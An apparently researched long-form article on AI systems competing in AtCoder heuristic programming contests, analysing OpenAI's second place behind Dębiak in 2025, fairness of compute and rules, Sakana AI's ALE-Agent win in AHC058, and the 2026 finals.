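Sampling noise in the lead depends on how much the gap between the two programs' scores varies across instances. If Dębiak's program were ahead by eight points on every instance, the average lead would be the same over 50 instances as over 2,000. If it were ahead by 40 points on some and behind by 20 on others, the average over 50 instances could easily be misleading.

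We can work out how likely a change of 3.2 points would be for different values of this spread, the standard deviation of the difference. The last column gives the chance of a change at least that large in either direction, assuming that the two programs were equally well suited to both sets of instances:

| Spread of the difference | Typical error of the gap on 50 instances | Chance of a change of 3.2 points or more |
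|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.7 points | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 points | 1.4 points | about 1 in 40 |
| 15 points | 2.1 points | about 1 in 7 |
| 20 points | 2.8 points | about 1 in 4 |

If the spread was 15 points or more, the change was fairly ordinary bad luck for Dębiak in the provisional test, and if it was 10, the change was unusual but possible. Two programs whose scores each vary independently by 10 points would have a spread of about 14. Programs built on similar ideas would have a smaller spread, because they would do badly on the same instances. If Dębiak's program worked as differently as Iwata thought, the two programs probably had different strengths, so a spread of 10 to 20 points is quite plausible, though this is a guess.

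An unrepresentative mix of small and large instances would not have been enough by itself to explain the smaller provisional lead. If Dębiak's lead had risen steadily from zero with 10 robots to 16 points with 100, it would have matched the eight-point average. To reduce that lead by 3.2 points, the provisional instances would have had to average 18 fewer robots than the expected 55. With 50 random instances, the typical error in that average is less than four. If chance reduced the lead, most of the reduction must have come from other features of the instances, such as how the robots' routes happened to cross.

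Dębiak had good reason to be confident that evening, even before the system test. With a spread of 15 points, his provisional lead of 4.6 points was a little more than twice the typical error, and the chance that the AI's program was really the better one would have been only 1 or 2 per cent.

After 2,000 instances, there was hardly any chance that luck with the instances had decided the result, though GovTech describes the AI as narrowly defeated. The final gap was almost eight points. With a spread of 15 points in the gap between the two programs on individual instances, the typical error of the final gap is a third of a point. Even in the most extreme case, where every instance gave one program full marks and the other zero, the final gap would still be three and a half times its typical error.

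### Overfitting and time-outs

Overfitting can explain the change in the lead only if choosing programs by their provisional scores inflated the AI's score more than Dębiak's, because equal inflation would not have affected the lead. No account of the match describes how the AI chose between versions of its program, or whether it relied more on practice instances than on provisional scores.

The formula gives an idea of how much overfitting a gain of 3.2 points would take. If the AI picked the best of 120 equally good versions, it would need about seven points of spread specific to each version, after removing whatever all versions had in common. With σ at 10 points, the correlation between versions would have to be below 0.5, which is low for revisions of the same program. At a more likely correlation of 0.9, the gain is 1.4 points, less than half of the change. The AI's versions were also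 surely not all equally good, since it changed its approach during the match and its early attempts would hardly have been in contention by the evening.

So the AI may have overfitted a little, but it would be hard to explain the whole change that way. Chance could explain all of it with fewer assumptions. The leader of a noisy ranking has probably had some good luck, so we should expect the leader's advantage to shrink on new instances. Dębiak led the provisional ranking and his advantage grew, so his provisional first place was not due to a lucky set of 50 instances.

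A more mundane possibility is that the AI's program ran out of time on some instances and scored zero on them, because of the slowdown AtCoder warns of in system tests. Search programs often use nearly all the time available, since more trials usually produce a shorter plan. If the AI averaged 85.9 per cent on the instances it finished, failing on only about 73 of the 2,000 would have lowered its average to 82.7. The lead over the AI would then have grown from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent without any overfitting or sampling noise. A program with a comfortable time margin would not have this problem, and there is no report that the AI's program ran out of time.

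### How far scores move in other contests

Final rankings often differ somewhat from provisional ones. The site competitiveprogramming.info lists both scores for an undated match on Topcoder, a contest platform whose Marathon Matches use the same heuristic format. Among the top nine in the final ranking, first and second place swapped between the provisional and final scores, as did fourth and sixth, while the other five entrants kept their positions.

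All of these changes were small. The eventual winner had been 0.2 per cent behind and finished 0.03 per cent ahead. The three entrants who finished fourth, fifth and sixth had been within 0.1 per cent of one another. Among the nine, no entrant's score relative to another's changed by more than about 0.8 per cent. Dębiak's score relative to the AI's rose by 3.8 per cent, about five times as much.

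The change in Tokyo looks large by that comparison, but we can't conclude from it that something unusual caused the change. The nine Topcoder entrants were within 5 per cent of one another, and their programs may well have behaved alike on most instances, which would keep the noise low. Dębiak and the AI were further apart, and their methods probably differed more. The Topcoder match is also only one example, with a different task and possibly a different number of instances.

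It does offer a small test of whether repeated submissions inflate provisional scores. The entrant who lost the most ground had submitted 11 times, which is consistent with the formula. But the winner, who gained on all the others, had submitted nine times, more than most of them. With nine people, any tendency for frequent submitters to fall back is too weak to see.

### What a comparison instance by instance would settle

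The best evidence about the 2025 match would be the difference between Dębiak's score and the AI's on each of the 2,000 instances. Anyone with both sets of scores from AtCoder's detailed standings could calculate the spread of those differences, which is only a guess in the table above.

They could then test the chance explanation by drawing 50 of the 2,000 instances at random, working out Dębiak's lead on those 50, and repeating this many thousands of times. If a lead of 5.5 per cent or less turns up in one draw out of six, chance is a good explanation. If it turns up in one out of 10,000, something else must have helped the AI in the provisional test or hurt it in the system test. Counting the AI's zeros would show whether time-outs were involved.

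The same data could show where Dębiak's advantage came from. With the published seeds, anyone can regenerate the instances and check whether his lead was larger when there were many robots or when the grid had initial walls. A similar lead on every kind of instance would suggest that his scheme was better throughout. If the AI was ahead on small instances and far behind on crowded ones, its weakness may have been specific to crowding.

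Dębiak's total in the standings without OpenAI must be the same or higher, because removing the AI can't improve the best answer on any instance. The increase is the number of points he lost because the AI had found the best plan. A large increase would mean that the AI was often the strongest entrant on individual instances and lost the contest because it was less consistent.

None of this would fully separate overfitting from bad luck, since both make a program look better on the provisional instances than on the final ones. Someone would also have to run the AI's earlier submissions on the 2,000 instances. If several versions with lower provisional scores did better there than its final submission, the AI had probably relied too much on the 50 provisional instances when choosing what to submit. If its last submission was also the best on the new instances, the AI chose well and its provisional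 score was just lucky.

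## Did the AI and the humans compete on equal terms?

AtCoder tested the finished programs on equal terms, running all of them on the same 2,000 instances in the system test. The entrants wrote those programs under conditions that were only partly equal. OpenAI almost certainly used far more computing power than any human finalist, but it did not disclose how much.

| Condition in 2025 | Human finalists | OpenAI's system | Equal? |
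|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten hours | Ten hours | Yes |
| Submissions | One every five minutes | One every five minutes | Yes |
| Machines that ran submitted programs | AtCoder's | AtCoder's | Yes |
| Computing power for writing and testing programs | Not described | Undisclosed | Almost certainly not |
| Human help during the match | None allowed | Reportedly none | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
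| Internet access | Not described | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Knowledge of the format | Years of contests | Training undisclosed | Hard to compare |

### Time and submissions

Both sides had the same ten hours, and there is no report of a staggered start. At the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, Google DeepMind's system started ten minutes after the human teams, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025).

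A language model can get through much more text than a person in the same time. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, where a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. In ten hours, one copy would write about 1.35 million words, while a person reading 250 words a minute would get through 150,000. OpenAI has not published its system's speed, and a model may waste much of its text on ideas that fail, but at the assumed speed it could waste most of it and still get through more than a person.

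People also get tired, and Dębiak wrote afterwards, in a post that Galka Reczko quotes, that he had slept for perhaps ten hours in three days. heise online links this to several competitions over those days, so some of his exhaustion came from his schedule rather than the ten-hour match. Nobody can say how many points he lost because of it, but he overtook the AI late in the day, when he should have been most tired.

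Every entrant had to wait five minutes between submissions, but this restricts an entrant less if they can test many programs without submitting them. How much they can test depends on their computing power.

### What "identical hardware" can mean

Edwards reported that all entrants, including OpenAI, had to use identical hardware provided by AtCoder. heise online, which cites his article for other details, repeats the claim and writes that humans and AI competed under the same technical conditions.

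The AI and the humans competed on equal terms on AtCoder's own machines, which ran the submitted programs. Each program had the same amount of time to find a plan, no matter how much computing power was used to write it.

OpenAI's model is very unlikely to have run on the same kind of computer as the human contestants used. The company has not published the model's size, but a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 200 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. A good desktop computer has 32 or 64. Systems like o3 normally run on specialised chips in data centres, and nothing suggests that AtCoder provided access to one.

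An intermediate possibility is that AtCoder gave every entrant the same kind of computer for testing programs, and OpenAI's model sent instructions to one of them from elsewhere. Entrants would then have had equal computing power for testing, and only the power used for thinking would have differed. AtCoder's contest page for the final does not settle this, because it sets no conditions for entrants' own machines.

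### How extra computing power could help

Extra computing power can help an entrant in two ways. One is by letting it test more versions of a program. At two seconds per instance, a computer with 16 cores can test 144 versions on 2,000 practice instances each during the match, if it does nothing else. An entrant with 1,000 cores could test 9,000 versions.

More testing also reveals smaller improvements. Detecting an improvement half as large requires four times as many test instances, so 1,000 cores can detect improvements about eight times smaller than 16 cores can. These small gains are useful when two programs are nearly equal, but they could have closed a gap of almost eight percentage points only if the AI had many of them left to find.

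The other way is to try more ideas. If one attempt at a task has a 2 per cent chance of finding an excellent scheme, three attempts have a 6 per cent chance and 100 have an 87 per cent chance. A person can program only a few schemes in ten hours, whereas a company can run 100 copies of a model at once. Heuristic contests suit this approach unusually well, because the company can score every program on practice instances and automatically keep the best one.

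The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so 100 copies would probably have less than an 87 per cent chance of success. If the model can't think of the scheme, more copies won't help. Iwata considered Dębiak's program completely different, so this may be what happened in Tokyo, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts its system made.

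### What OpenAI disclosed about the system

OpenAI disclosed little beyond the fact that an internal reasoning model similar to o3 worked unaided for ten hours. It did not say how many copies ran, what they cost, what instructions they had, or whether they could run code or see the rankings.

Before the match, a reader commenting on *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) asked whether OpenAI would enter o3-pro and o4-mini-high, which anyone could use, or a stronger internal model. The thread shows no reply.

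OpenAI disclosed more about some later contests. Willison reports that an OpenAI researcher confirmed in September 2025 that the company's ICPC system could execute code but had no internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system in the 2026 finals also had no internet access and consisted of a model with a small amount of software for using more computing power during the contest. The July 2025 system may have worked similarly, but these statements are about other systems.

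### Human help and internet access

The final was an individual contest, so the human finalists could not work in teams. The Decoder reports that the AI ran "completely on its own". That would rule out an engineer suggesting an approach or choosing between programs, but it is less clear whether someone could restart the system after a crash. People at OpenAI had built the model and the software around it before the contest.

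The accounts of the match don't establish whether the finalists or the AI could use the internet. Stanisław Eysmont, a friend of Dębiak's whom Galka Reczko interviewed, described the match as having "no documentation, no prompts", but he was praising his friend and did not cite a rule. The AI needed some connection to receive the task and submit programs, but it could have had access to AtCoder's site without being able to search the web.

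Internet access could have let competitors see how rivals were approaching the task. atcoder_official had announced that the live stream would include AI-generated explanations of contestants' submitted code, with English translations. If these appeared soon after each submission, anyone able to watch could have learned from them. There is no sign that anyone did, and a finalist who held an idea back until late in the day would have revealed little. Still, an organiser who wants a fair comparison should block the stream for both sides.

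### Preparation for the format

The task was new to everyone, but both sides could prepare for the format. The human finalists had years of contest experience, and OpenAI's model may have learned from published solutions in training.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI has stressed that its systems in this run of contests were not trained specifically for each competition. A company could truthfully say this even if it had trained its model on programming in general, including many old contest tasks. It could also have written software to handle practice instances and five-minute waits, since that doesn't require training the model.

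Dębiak said he learned of the AI's entry about a week before the match, which left him little time to prepare for it. Knowing earlier might not have helped much, since entrants in a heuristic contest can't interfere with one another's programs. He also said he wrote his program in a plain editor with basic autocomplete, so he won without an AI assistant.

Dębiak thought that the AI's presence had raised his score. He presumably meant that chasing the AI pushed him to write a better program, since the scoring formula never raises anyone's relative score when a rival is added. A rival who is well ahead also shows that much better plans exist. If he was right, he might have written a weaker program in a final without the AI.

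### Sponsorship and the exhibition match

OpenAI sponsored the final and also competed in it. AtCoder's contest page includes a message from OpenAI wishing the participants luck.

OpenAI's system had not qualified through the points table. AtCoder let it in for a special exhibition match, and its site lists the exhibition standings separately from the ordinary ones. The system came second in the exhibition but held no place in the championship, so second place in the ordinary standings belongs to the best human after Dębiak. The contest was also unrated, so losing to the AI could not lower anyone's rating.

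OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it both sponsored the contest and competed in it, but the contest's design left it few ways to influence the result. AtCoder set the task, fixed the test cases in advance and ran the programs. There is no evidence that OpenAI saw the task early.

The company's choice of event is a more realistic concern. In 2025 OpenAI entered the heuristic division but not the algorithm division, for which its models were not yet good enough. A company that picks its contests will tend to pick those where it expects to do well, so its results make its systems look better at programming overall than they are. But AtCoder announced the match the day before and streamed it, so OpenAI could not have hidden a poor result.

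### AtCoder's rules for ordinary entrants

On 16 June, a month before the final, AtCoder (2025) published rules on generative AI for its open heuristic contests. The rules allow entrants to use AI for much of the work, but not to automate generating and choosing programs.

| Use of generative AI | June 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Translating the task or explaining an algorithm | Allowed |
| Suggesting a strategy, writing code or fixing bugs | Allowed |
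| Sending a prompt again by hand because the code had a bug | Allowed |
| An agent that works through many steps from one prompt | Allowed, unless it runs test cases and generates or selects several candidates |
| A script that sends one prompt 100 times and compares the resulting programs | Banned |

AtCoder cites research showing that generating many candidates and selecting among them can be extremely effective in short contests, where people have little time for trial and error. It feared a "pay-to-win" contest in which money or computing power influences the result. It also regards the AHC as a competition between humans and wants human creativity to remain central.

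AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) calls the ban a preventive measure and states that most earlier uses of AI would not have broken it. The rules apply to every heuristic contest, short or long, from AHC049 onwards. They seem to cover the human finalists in Tokyo too, who in that case could have asked a chatbot for ideas if they had access to one.

Money can still give entrants an advantage under the ban. They may use tools like Optuna, which automatically tries different parameter settings for a program, as long as no generative AI is involved. Someone with 1,000 cores can therefore tune a program much more thoroughly than someone with 16. AtCoder accepts this because a person designed the strategy being tuned.

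An autonomous agent can't compete normally under these rules. To improve a program without human help, it has to write a version, run it, check the score and decide what to keep, and AtCoder bans that process. Sakana AI needed permission even before the rules existed, and its agent entered AHC047 in May 2025 with AtCoder's consent, according to the company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

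OpenAI's system had the same time limit and submission rules as the humans, but it almost certainly also tested its own programs and chose between them. If so, it worked in a way that AtCoder forbids for ordinary entrants, and The Decoder's statement that it competed under the same rules as the humans needs qualifying.

Assistance has since become harder to distinguish from automation. In August 2026, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* reported that some chat services now repeatedly test and improve code after an ordinary prompt, so an entrant could break the rule just by asking for help. In response, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans generative AI in short contests. The main exceptions are approved code completion and set prompts for translating the problem statement or converting AtCoder's tools to another programming language.

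### Equal time or equal resources?

Whether the match was fair depends on what a fair contest should hold equal. On one view, it is enough that everyone gets the same task and the same deadline, and that the best program wins. Programming contests have never made entrants equal in experience or talent, and AtCoder's open contests don't make their computers equal either. A delivery company that needs a route planner by the evening would take the same view, because it cares about how good the planner is, and perhaps about the price, but not about how many processors its author used.

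On the other view, a contest should compare what entrants achieve with similar costs and effort. If one side can run hundreds of attempts at once and the other is a single tired person, the result partly measures their budgets. AtCoder has warned about "pay-to-win" in its own open contests, but it set this concern aside for the exhibition.

The AI's second place is a solid achievement by the equal-time standard. In July 2025 OpenAI, using whatever resources it chose, could produce a better program within ten hours than all but one of the finalists. But some of the people the AI beat might have done better with the same computing power, so the result does not show that it was more skilful than they were.

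Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the AI's result by the equal-cost standard, because OpenAI's disclosures are compatible with very different amounts of computing. Suppose a data-centre chip costs $3 an hour and a top programmer $150. Fifty chips would then cost $1,500 for ten hours, the same as the programmer, while 5,000 chips would cost $150,000. OpenAI's disclosures don't rule out either number. Later contests don't resolve the question, though Sakana AI's agent won an open contest in December 2025 with only about $1,300 of computing.

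Comparing total effort is harder still. Dębiak had spent much of his life learning to write such programs, and OpenAI had spent a great deal on training models. But OpenAI can use a trained model for many other jobs at the same time, so it would be wrong to charge the whole training cost to one match.

Dębiak's win stands whether the contest is judged by time or by computing power, since he had the same ten hours as the AI and almost certainly far less computing power. The unknown amount of computing power OpenAI used matters more for what people could have predicted from the AI's defeat. If OpenAI had used only a few chips, it might have closed some of the gap by using more, but if it had already used thousands, it probably needed a better model to win.

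## How does an AI agent compete, and how did one win an open contest?

OpenAI disclosed little about how its system worked in Tokyo. Sakana AI has been more open about its entrant, ALE-Agent, and has published the logs of the run that won AHC058 in December 2025. ALE-Agent sends requests to commercial language models, runs the code they return and chooses which programs to develop further. It competes on AtCoder as "fishylene", with AtCoder's permission.

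### How the agent develops a program

Imajuku and colleagues describe a version of the agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent sends the model the full task statement, and the model proposes methods and writes the first programs, with no human-written program to start from.

The agent runs every program on the same 50 local instances. It records how often the program gives a legal answer within the time limit, and how good those answers are. With 13 instances running at once, testing a program takes about ten seconds.

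The agent then picks the most promising program and asks the model for 30 new versions of it in parallel. Each request contains the program, its score on every instance, the best program found so far, and one of four pieces of advice, chosen at random. One is about making the program faster, two are about improving simulated annealing, and one is about beam search. The model writes a plan for improving the program, then has three attempts at coding it. The agent keeps the best attempt, adds the 30 results to its pool and picks again.

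Suppose the first round produces program A with 82 points and program B with 79. The agent develops A first, but none of the 30 new versions scores above 78. The agent never develops the same program twice, so it turns to B, and one of B's new versions scores 88. If it had kept only its latest program, it would still be revising versions of A. The pool lets the agent back out of a dead end, much as accepting a longer route does in simulated annealing.

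The agent generates about 1,000 programs in four hours. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program a dozen times at most in a contest of that length. Testing the agent's programs one after another at ten seconds each would take almost three hours, so extra calls to the model would help little without extra computers for testing.

In its first live contest, the agent checked its best program every five minutes and submitted it to AtCoder only if it had improved. Choosing the best of 1,000 programs by their scores on 50 fixed instances is subject to the bias described earlier. If scores vary by 10 points between instances and have a correlation of 0.9 between programs, the top-scoring program's average is about 1.4 points too high. AtCoder uses other instances, so the score there isn't inflated, but the agent may submit a program slightly worse than its best.

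### What the advice and the search contribute

The design puts expert knowledge of heuristic methods into the requests, including how to design the moves in simulated annealing and how to make each trial faster. It also uses a wide search, with 30 versions at a time instead of one.

To find out how much each idea helps, Imajuku and colleagues ran three versions of the agent on ten past AHC tasks, five short and five long. They scored the results in AtCoder's "performance" points, which convert a rank in one contest into a number like a chess rating. The average for human contestants is about 1,260.

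| Version of the agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | All ten | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version at a time, no expert advice | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| Expert advice and three attempts per plan added | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| Wide search added | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The wide search raised the average by 615 points, from about the middle of the human field to the top 7 per cent, while the step before it added only 97.

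The smaller gain, 97 points, could easily be luck, because the researchers ran each version only once per task. If the same agent's result on a task varies by 300 points from run to run, the difference between two ten-task averages has a typical error of about 134 points. The 97-point gain is smaller than that error, while the 615-point gain is more than four times as large. We also can't credit the 97 points to expert knowledge alone, because the same step gave the model three attempts at coding each plan.

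The wide search also used many more model replies. Dividing the cost per task by the cost per reply gives about 82 replies for the second version and 890 for the third. The test therefore doesn't show whether the search chose well among programs or just produced more of them. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a reply can take several minutes and an agent that waits for each one before requesting the next can't collect 890 in four hours.

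All three versions had at most four hours per task, even on long tasks where human entrants had more than a week. That may explain some of the gap between 2,285 on short tasks and 1,474 on long ones. Sakana AI also reports that the agent struggled when a task called for something other than simulated annealing, or required running experiments and using the program's behaviour to decide what to do next.

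### 154th and 21st place

ALE-Agent first entered a live contest, AHC046, in spring 2025. This early agent used the wide search but not the expert advice. It ran two searches in parallel, each with a target of 50 new versions at a time, and came 154th, in the top 16 per cent. Its 1,915 performance points were close to the 1,879 that the full agent averaged on past tasks.

On 18 May 2025 it came 21st among more than 1,000 entrants in AHC047, another four-hour contest. Sakana AI attributes the result to two improvements. One was a faster way to calculate scores using the Poisson distribution, a formula that gives the chance of a rare event from its average frequency. If something happens twice on average in a long random process, the chance that it happens at least once is about 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent. A program that uses the formula doesn't have to work through the whole process, so it has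 time for more trials.

The other improvement was a wider range of moves in simulated annealing. The agent's first annealing program would have come 82nd, and its final one came 21st.

The agent also made mistakes that an experienced contestant would probably have avoided. Sometimes it failed to fix a bug, or repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how long its code would take to run. It also kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score. Because it had hundreds of other versions in progress, it could lose many of them without much harm.

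Later in 2025 the agent continued to enter contests. Sakana AI reports that it often ranked highly but didn't win until AHC058.

### The apple task

AHC058 was a four-hour contest held on 14 December 2025. The setter was Hiroomi Nochide, a leading contestant who competes as itigo and works for the optimisation company ALGO ARTIS. He based the task, "Apple Incremental Game", on video games in which players spend what they earn on ways to earn faster.

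There are ten kinds of machine, each with four levels. A level-0 machine makes apples, a level-1 machine makes level-0 machines of the same kind, and so on up to level 3. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a paper about a later AI system that attempted the same task, gives the rules for each turn. A machine produces nothing until the program has spent apples to strengthen it. Each further strengthening takes more apples and makes all machines of that kind and level more productive. The program can strengthen one kind of machine at one level per turn, and its goal is to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns.

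The higher levels greatly increase production. If one kind starts with one machine at each level, and each machine makes one item per turn, the level-0 machine alone would make 500 apples in 500 turns. All four levels together would make about 500⁴/24, or 2.6 billion.

But a level-3 machine needs time to pay for itself, because its products must pass down through three levels before they become apples. The kinds also differ greatly in price, and the ones that produce the most apples tend to be expensive. A good plan may therefore start with a cheap kind, use its apples to buy a better one, and spend everything on that kind for the rest of the game.

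### The setter's solutions

AtCoder published six solutions of increasing strength by itigo (2025), in *AHC 058 解説*, slides that explain the task. The table gives the rank that each would have earned, with ALE-Agent's winning score from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) in the last row:

| Program | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy method | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th |
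| Stronger greedy method | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy method, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |
| ALE-Agent | 848,373,282 | 1st |

The plain annealing program starts with a nearly empty plan and changes, adds, removes or swaps purchases. According to itigo, it is good at deciding when to buy but bad at deciding which kind of machine to invest in. It rarely moves from a plan built around a cheap kind of machine to one built around an expensive kind.

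His stronger greedy method deals with this by trying each machine in turn as the main investment. It first buys whatever will let it afford that machine soonest. It then spends only on that kind, choosing the purchases that would leave it with the most apples if it bought nothing more. A longer version also tries each cheaper machine it could buy on the way.

Beam search keeps up to 5,000 partial plans at each turn and merges plans that contain the same purchases in a different order. It is good at choosing among kinds of machine but weaker at investments that take a long time to pay off. Annealing can then correct the timing, so the two methods together do better than either alone.

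### Virtual power

ALE-Agent's winning program also builds a plan greedily and then improves it by annealing. The greedy stage values machines that aren't working yet as though they were, a rule named "virtual power" in the agent's notes.

A small example shows why this helps. There is one kind of machine, with two levels and one machine at each level. Neither machine works yet. The program has six apples and five turns. Strengthening a level costs three apples and makes all its machines work, including any added later. In each turn, the program first makes its purchase. Each working level-0 machine then makes one apple. Finally, the level-1 machine, if it is working, makes one more level-0 machine.

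The program can afford both purchases, but it has to choose which to make first:

| Turn | Apples made if level 0 comes first | Apples made if level 1 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 14 |

Starting with level 1 is better, because the program then has an extra apple-making machine from the second turn onwards. But a greedy method that scores each purchase by how many apples it would produce by itself buys level 0 first and ends with 11 apples. By itself, level 0 would make five apples in five turns, while level 1 would make none because it would only add machines that don't work.

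Now suppose the program values level 1 as if the machines it builds were already working. They would make 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 apples, compared with 5 for level 0. The program buys level 1 first, strengthens level 0 on the next turn and ends with 14 apples. The estimate of 15 is one too high, but it leads to the right choice.

The setter's stronger greedy method would find the same plan by trying level 1 as its main investment, buying it immediately and then strengthening level 0. The real task has four levels and rising prices, which make the right amount of virtual power harder to determine. If the amount is too high, the program buys machines it never gets to use. ALE-Agent's greedy method has adjustable parameters and some randomness, so the program can generate different plans and start the annealing from a good one.

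### Rebuilding large parts of a plan

The annealing stage makes the usual small changes, such as replacing one purchase or swapping two. Three other kinds of move rebuild a large part of the plan with a greedy method. According to Sakana AI's analysis, these large moves contributed significantly to the final score.

Large moves help because a single purchase of a new kind of machine is often worthless. Suppose switching ten purchases to a better kind would improve a plan, but each of the first five switches makes it worse by 2 points because there are still too few of the new machines. At a temperature of 1, annealing accepts each of those switches with probability e⁻², or 14 per cent. The chance of accepting all five is e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and the program would also have to propose the right five. A large move changes all ten purchases together, so the program only compares the finished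 plan with the old one.

Iwata, who runs the AHC, considered the choice of main and intermediate investments essentially the core of the task. The setter's approach was to make this choice first, by comparing many rough plans and then refining the promising ones. ALE-Agent's program could still change its main investment during the annealing.

The program was also very fast. It used precomputed tables, skipped repeated calculations and simulated the effects of a plan with an efficient formula. Sakana AI points out that a person would hardly have had time to make so many detailed optimisations by hand in four hours.

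### The four hours of AHC058

By December the agent used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In four hours it called the first 2,654 times and the second 2,119 times, or about 20 calls a minute in total. The calls cost around $1,000, or 21 cents each, and computers and other infrastructure brought the total to about $1,300. A programmer paid $150 an hour would have cost $600 for the same time. Neither figure includes the earlier work of developing the agent or learning to program.

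This version also summarised what a batch of programs had revealed about the task and included these lessons in later requests. The full agent in the 2025 tests had left out summaries of earlier attempts because a shared history might have made its programs too similar. According to Sakana AI, the logs show that the agent compared machine purchases to compound interest, worked out fast calculations early on, and noted that differences in the opening strategy had large effects later.

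Sakana AI thinks these lessons were important to the win, along with the number of calls and the built-in expert knowledge. It has not established which mattered most. Doing so would require more runs, each with one component removed, as in the 2025 tests.

The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, but its first submission took first place. The contestant yosupo caught up, and the two were nearly level for a while. After about two and a half hours the agent regained first place and kept it until the end. According to Sakana AI, it finished ahead of 804 human entrants.

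The agent scored 848,373,282, about 2.0 million points (0.24 per cent) more than itigo's best published solution. That solution would have come fifth, so yosupo, in second place, must have scored more than it did, and the agent won by less than 0.24 per cent. The top scores were very close. Adding annealing to beam search had gained itigo about 2.3 million points, which is more than the agent's lead over the resulting solution.

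Such a small margin leaves some room for luck. A system test would have reduced it, but AHC058 probably didn't have one. Most short contests don't, and AtCoder's rules for AHC057, the previous contest, don't mention one. Even if the ranking used 300 instances, the top of AtCoder's usual range, chance could plausibly have decided the order of the top two if the difference between their scores varied by more than about 2 per cent from one instance to the next.

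Repeated submissions probably didn't let the agent benefit unfairly from that luck. If the wait between submissions was five minutes, as in AHC057, the agent could submit about 24 programs after its late start, while a human who began early could submit almost 50. Luck in the choice of instances can't explain how the agent got into contention, since it finished about 20 million points above the plain annealing program that would have come 46th.

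### Did the agent discover a new algorithm?

Sakana AI describes the winning program as a novel algorithm that the agent discovered on its own, and says it outperformed the setters' intended solution. The scores support the claim about performance, although a solution written to explain a task is not necessarily the best its author could produce.

The claim of novelty needs more qualification. The setter expected the overall scheme, a greedy plan followed by annealing, and used it himself. Iwata wrote that yosupo's program, like the agent's, changed big parts of the plan at once, so at least one person had much the same idea during the same four hours. Researchers in logistics have used this technique, known as large neighbourhood search, since the 1990s.

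The way ALE-Agent applied the method to this task does seem to have been new, at least to the organisers. Iwata thought the agent had probably gained its advantage over yosupo by using varied greedy methods to rebuild the plan. In earlier contests, he had seen it choose methods that setters anticipated and earn its places by coding and tuning them well. This time, he was impressed that it had gone beyond what the problem's author expected.

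The setter thought the task would be hard for language models, because a good greedy method seemed to require insights that people get from experimenting, and he was "stunned to see fishylene win". After reading the logs, he reported that those insights never appeared in them and that people had still done better at the greedy part. The agent won with an annealing method he hadn't foreseen, after trying a vast number of variations.

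itigo was right about the agent's weakness but wrong that it would prevent a high score. His account also suggests that the virtual power rule, though ingenious, did not put the agent ahead. A fair description is that the agent found an unusually effective combination of known techniques for a new task. Sakana AI claimed much more than this when it said the win proves AI capable of "original scientific discovery".

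An AI system that keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem has since scored slightly higher on the same task. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports its score as 848,414,228, about 0.005 per cent above ALE-Agent's. The system attempted the task after the contest, so it had no live rank.

### Was it the first AI win?

Sakana AI calls AHC058 the first known case of an AI agent winning a major optimisation contest in real time. The best earlier result was OpenAI's second place in July. When Imajuku and colleagues reviewed previous research in 2025, they knew of only one study of AI in score-based contests, in which a model improved parts of a human-written program.

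The word "known" is necessary because someone could have secretly entered an AI system, which would have broken AtCoder's rules, and nobody could have detected it from the ranking alone. "Major" is more debatable. AHC058 had a large field that included some of the world's best contestants, but AtCoder holds between 10 and 18 open contests a year, and short ones such as AHC058 count half as much as long ones towards the 2026 finals. The win was the first known AI win in a well-established series, at a lower level than the World Tour Finals.

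### Results beyond AHC058

Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2,592 for the agent across its contests, which would place it 66th among active AtCoder users. AtCoder's ratings favour an entrant's best results, so the win raised this figure. Sakana AI acknowledges that the agent didn't consistently match the best humans. The company next aimed for steadier results and better performance in contests that last several days.

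Other tasks were much less suited to language models. In AHC060, contestants had to collect ice cream by moving around a graph. The setter, tomerun, explained in slides in early 2026 that he chose this task partly because language models struggled badly when he left the whole task to them (tomerun, 2026, *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 060)*). He also chose it because contestants could reach a good score by steadily improving a greedy method, without annealing or beam search. He was describing models working without human guidance, and he doesn't say whether anyone gave them thousands of attempts, as Sakana AI did in AHC058.

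## What changed at the 2026 World Tour Finals?

OpenAI's system won the heuristic match at the World Tour Finals in July 2026. According to Understanding AI, Dębiak, who had beaten the company's 2025 entrant, said the new one had "completely demolished human competitors". The match lasted two days instead of ten hours, and the organisers had chosen a task meant to help the humans. OpenAI had a much newer model, and Dębiak was no longer among the finalists. With so many changes at once, it is hard to say how much each affected the result.

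| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten hours on one day | Two days |
| Overnight break in submissions | None | 22:00 to 08:00 |
| Wait between submissions | Five minutes | Five minutes |
| First, second and third prizes | 500,000, 200,000 and 100,000 yen | 1,000,000, 300,000 and 100,000 yen |
| Extra prize for beating the AI | None | 600,000 yen |
| OpenAI's model | Similar to o3 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 |
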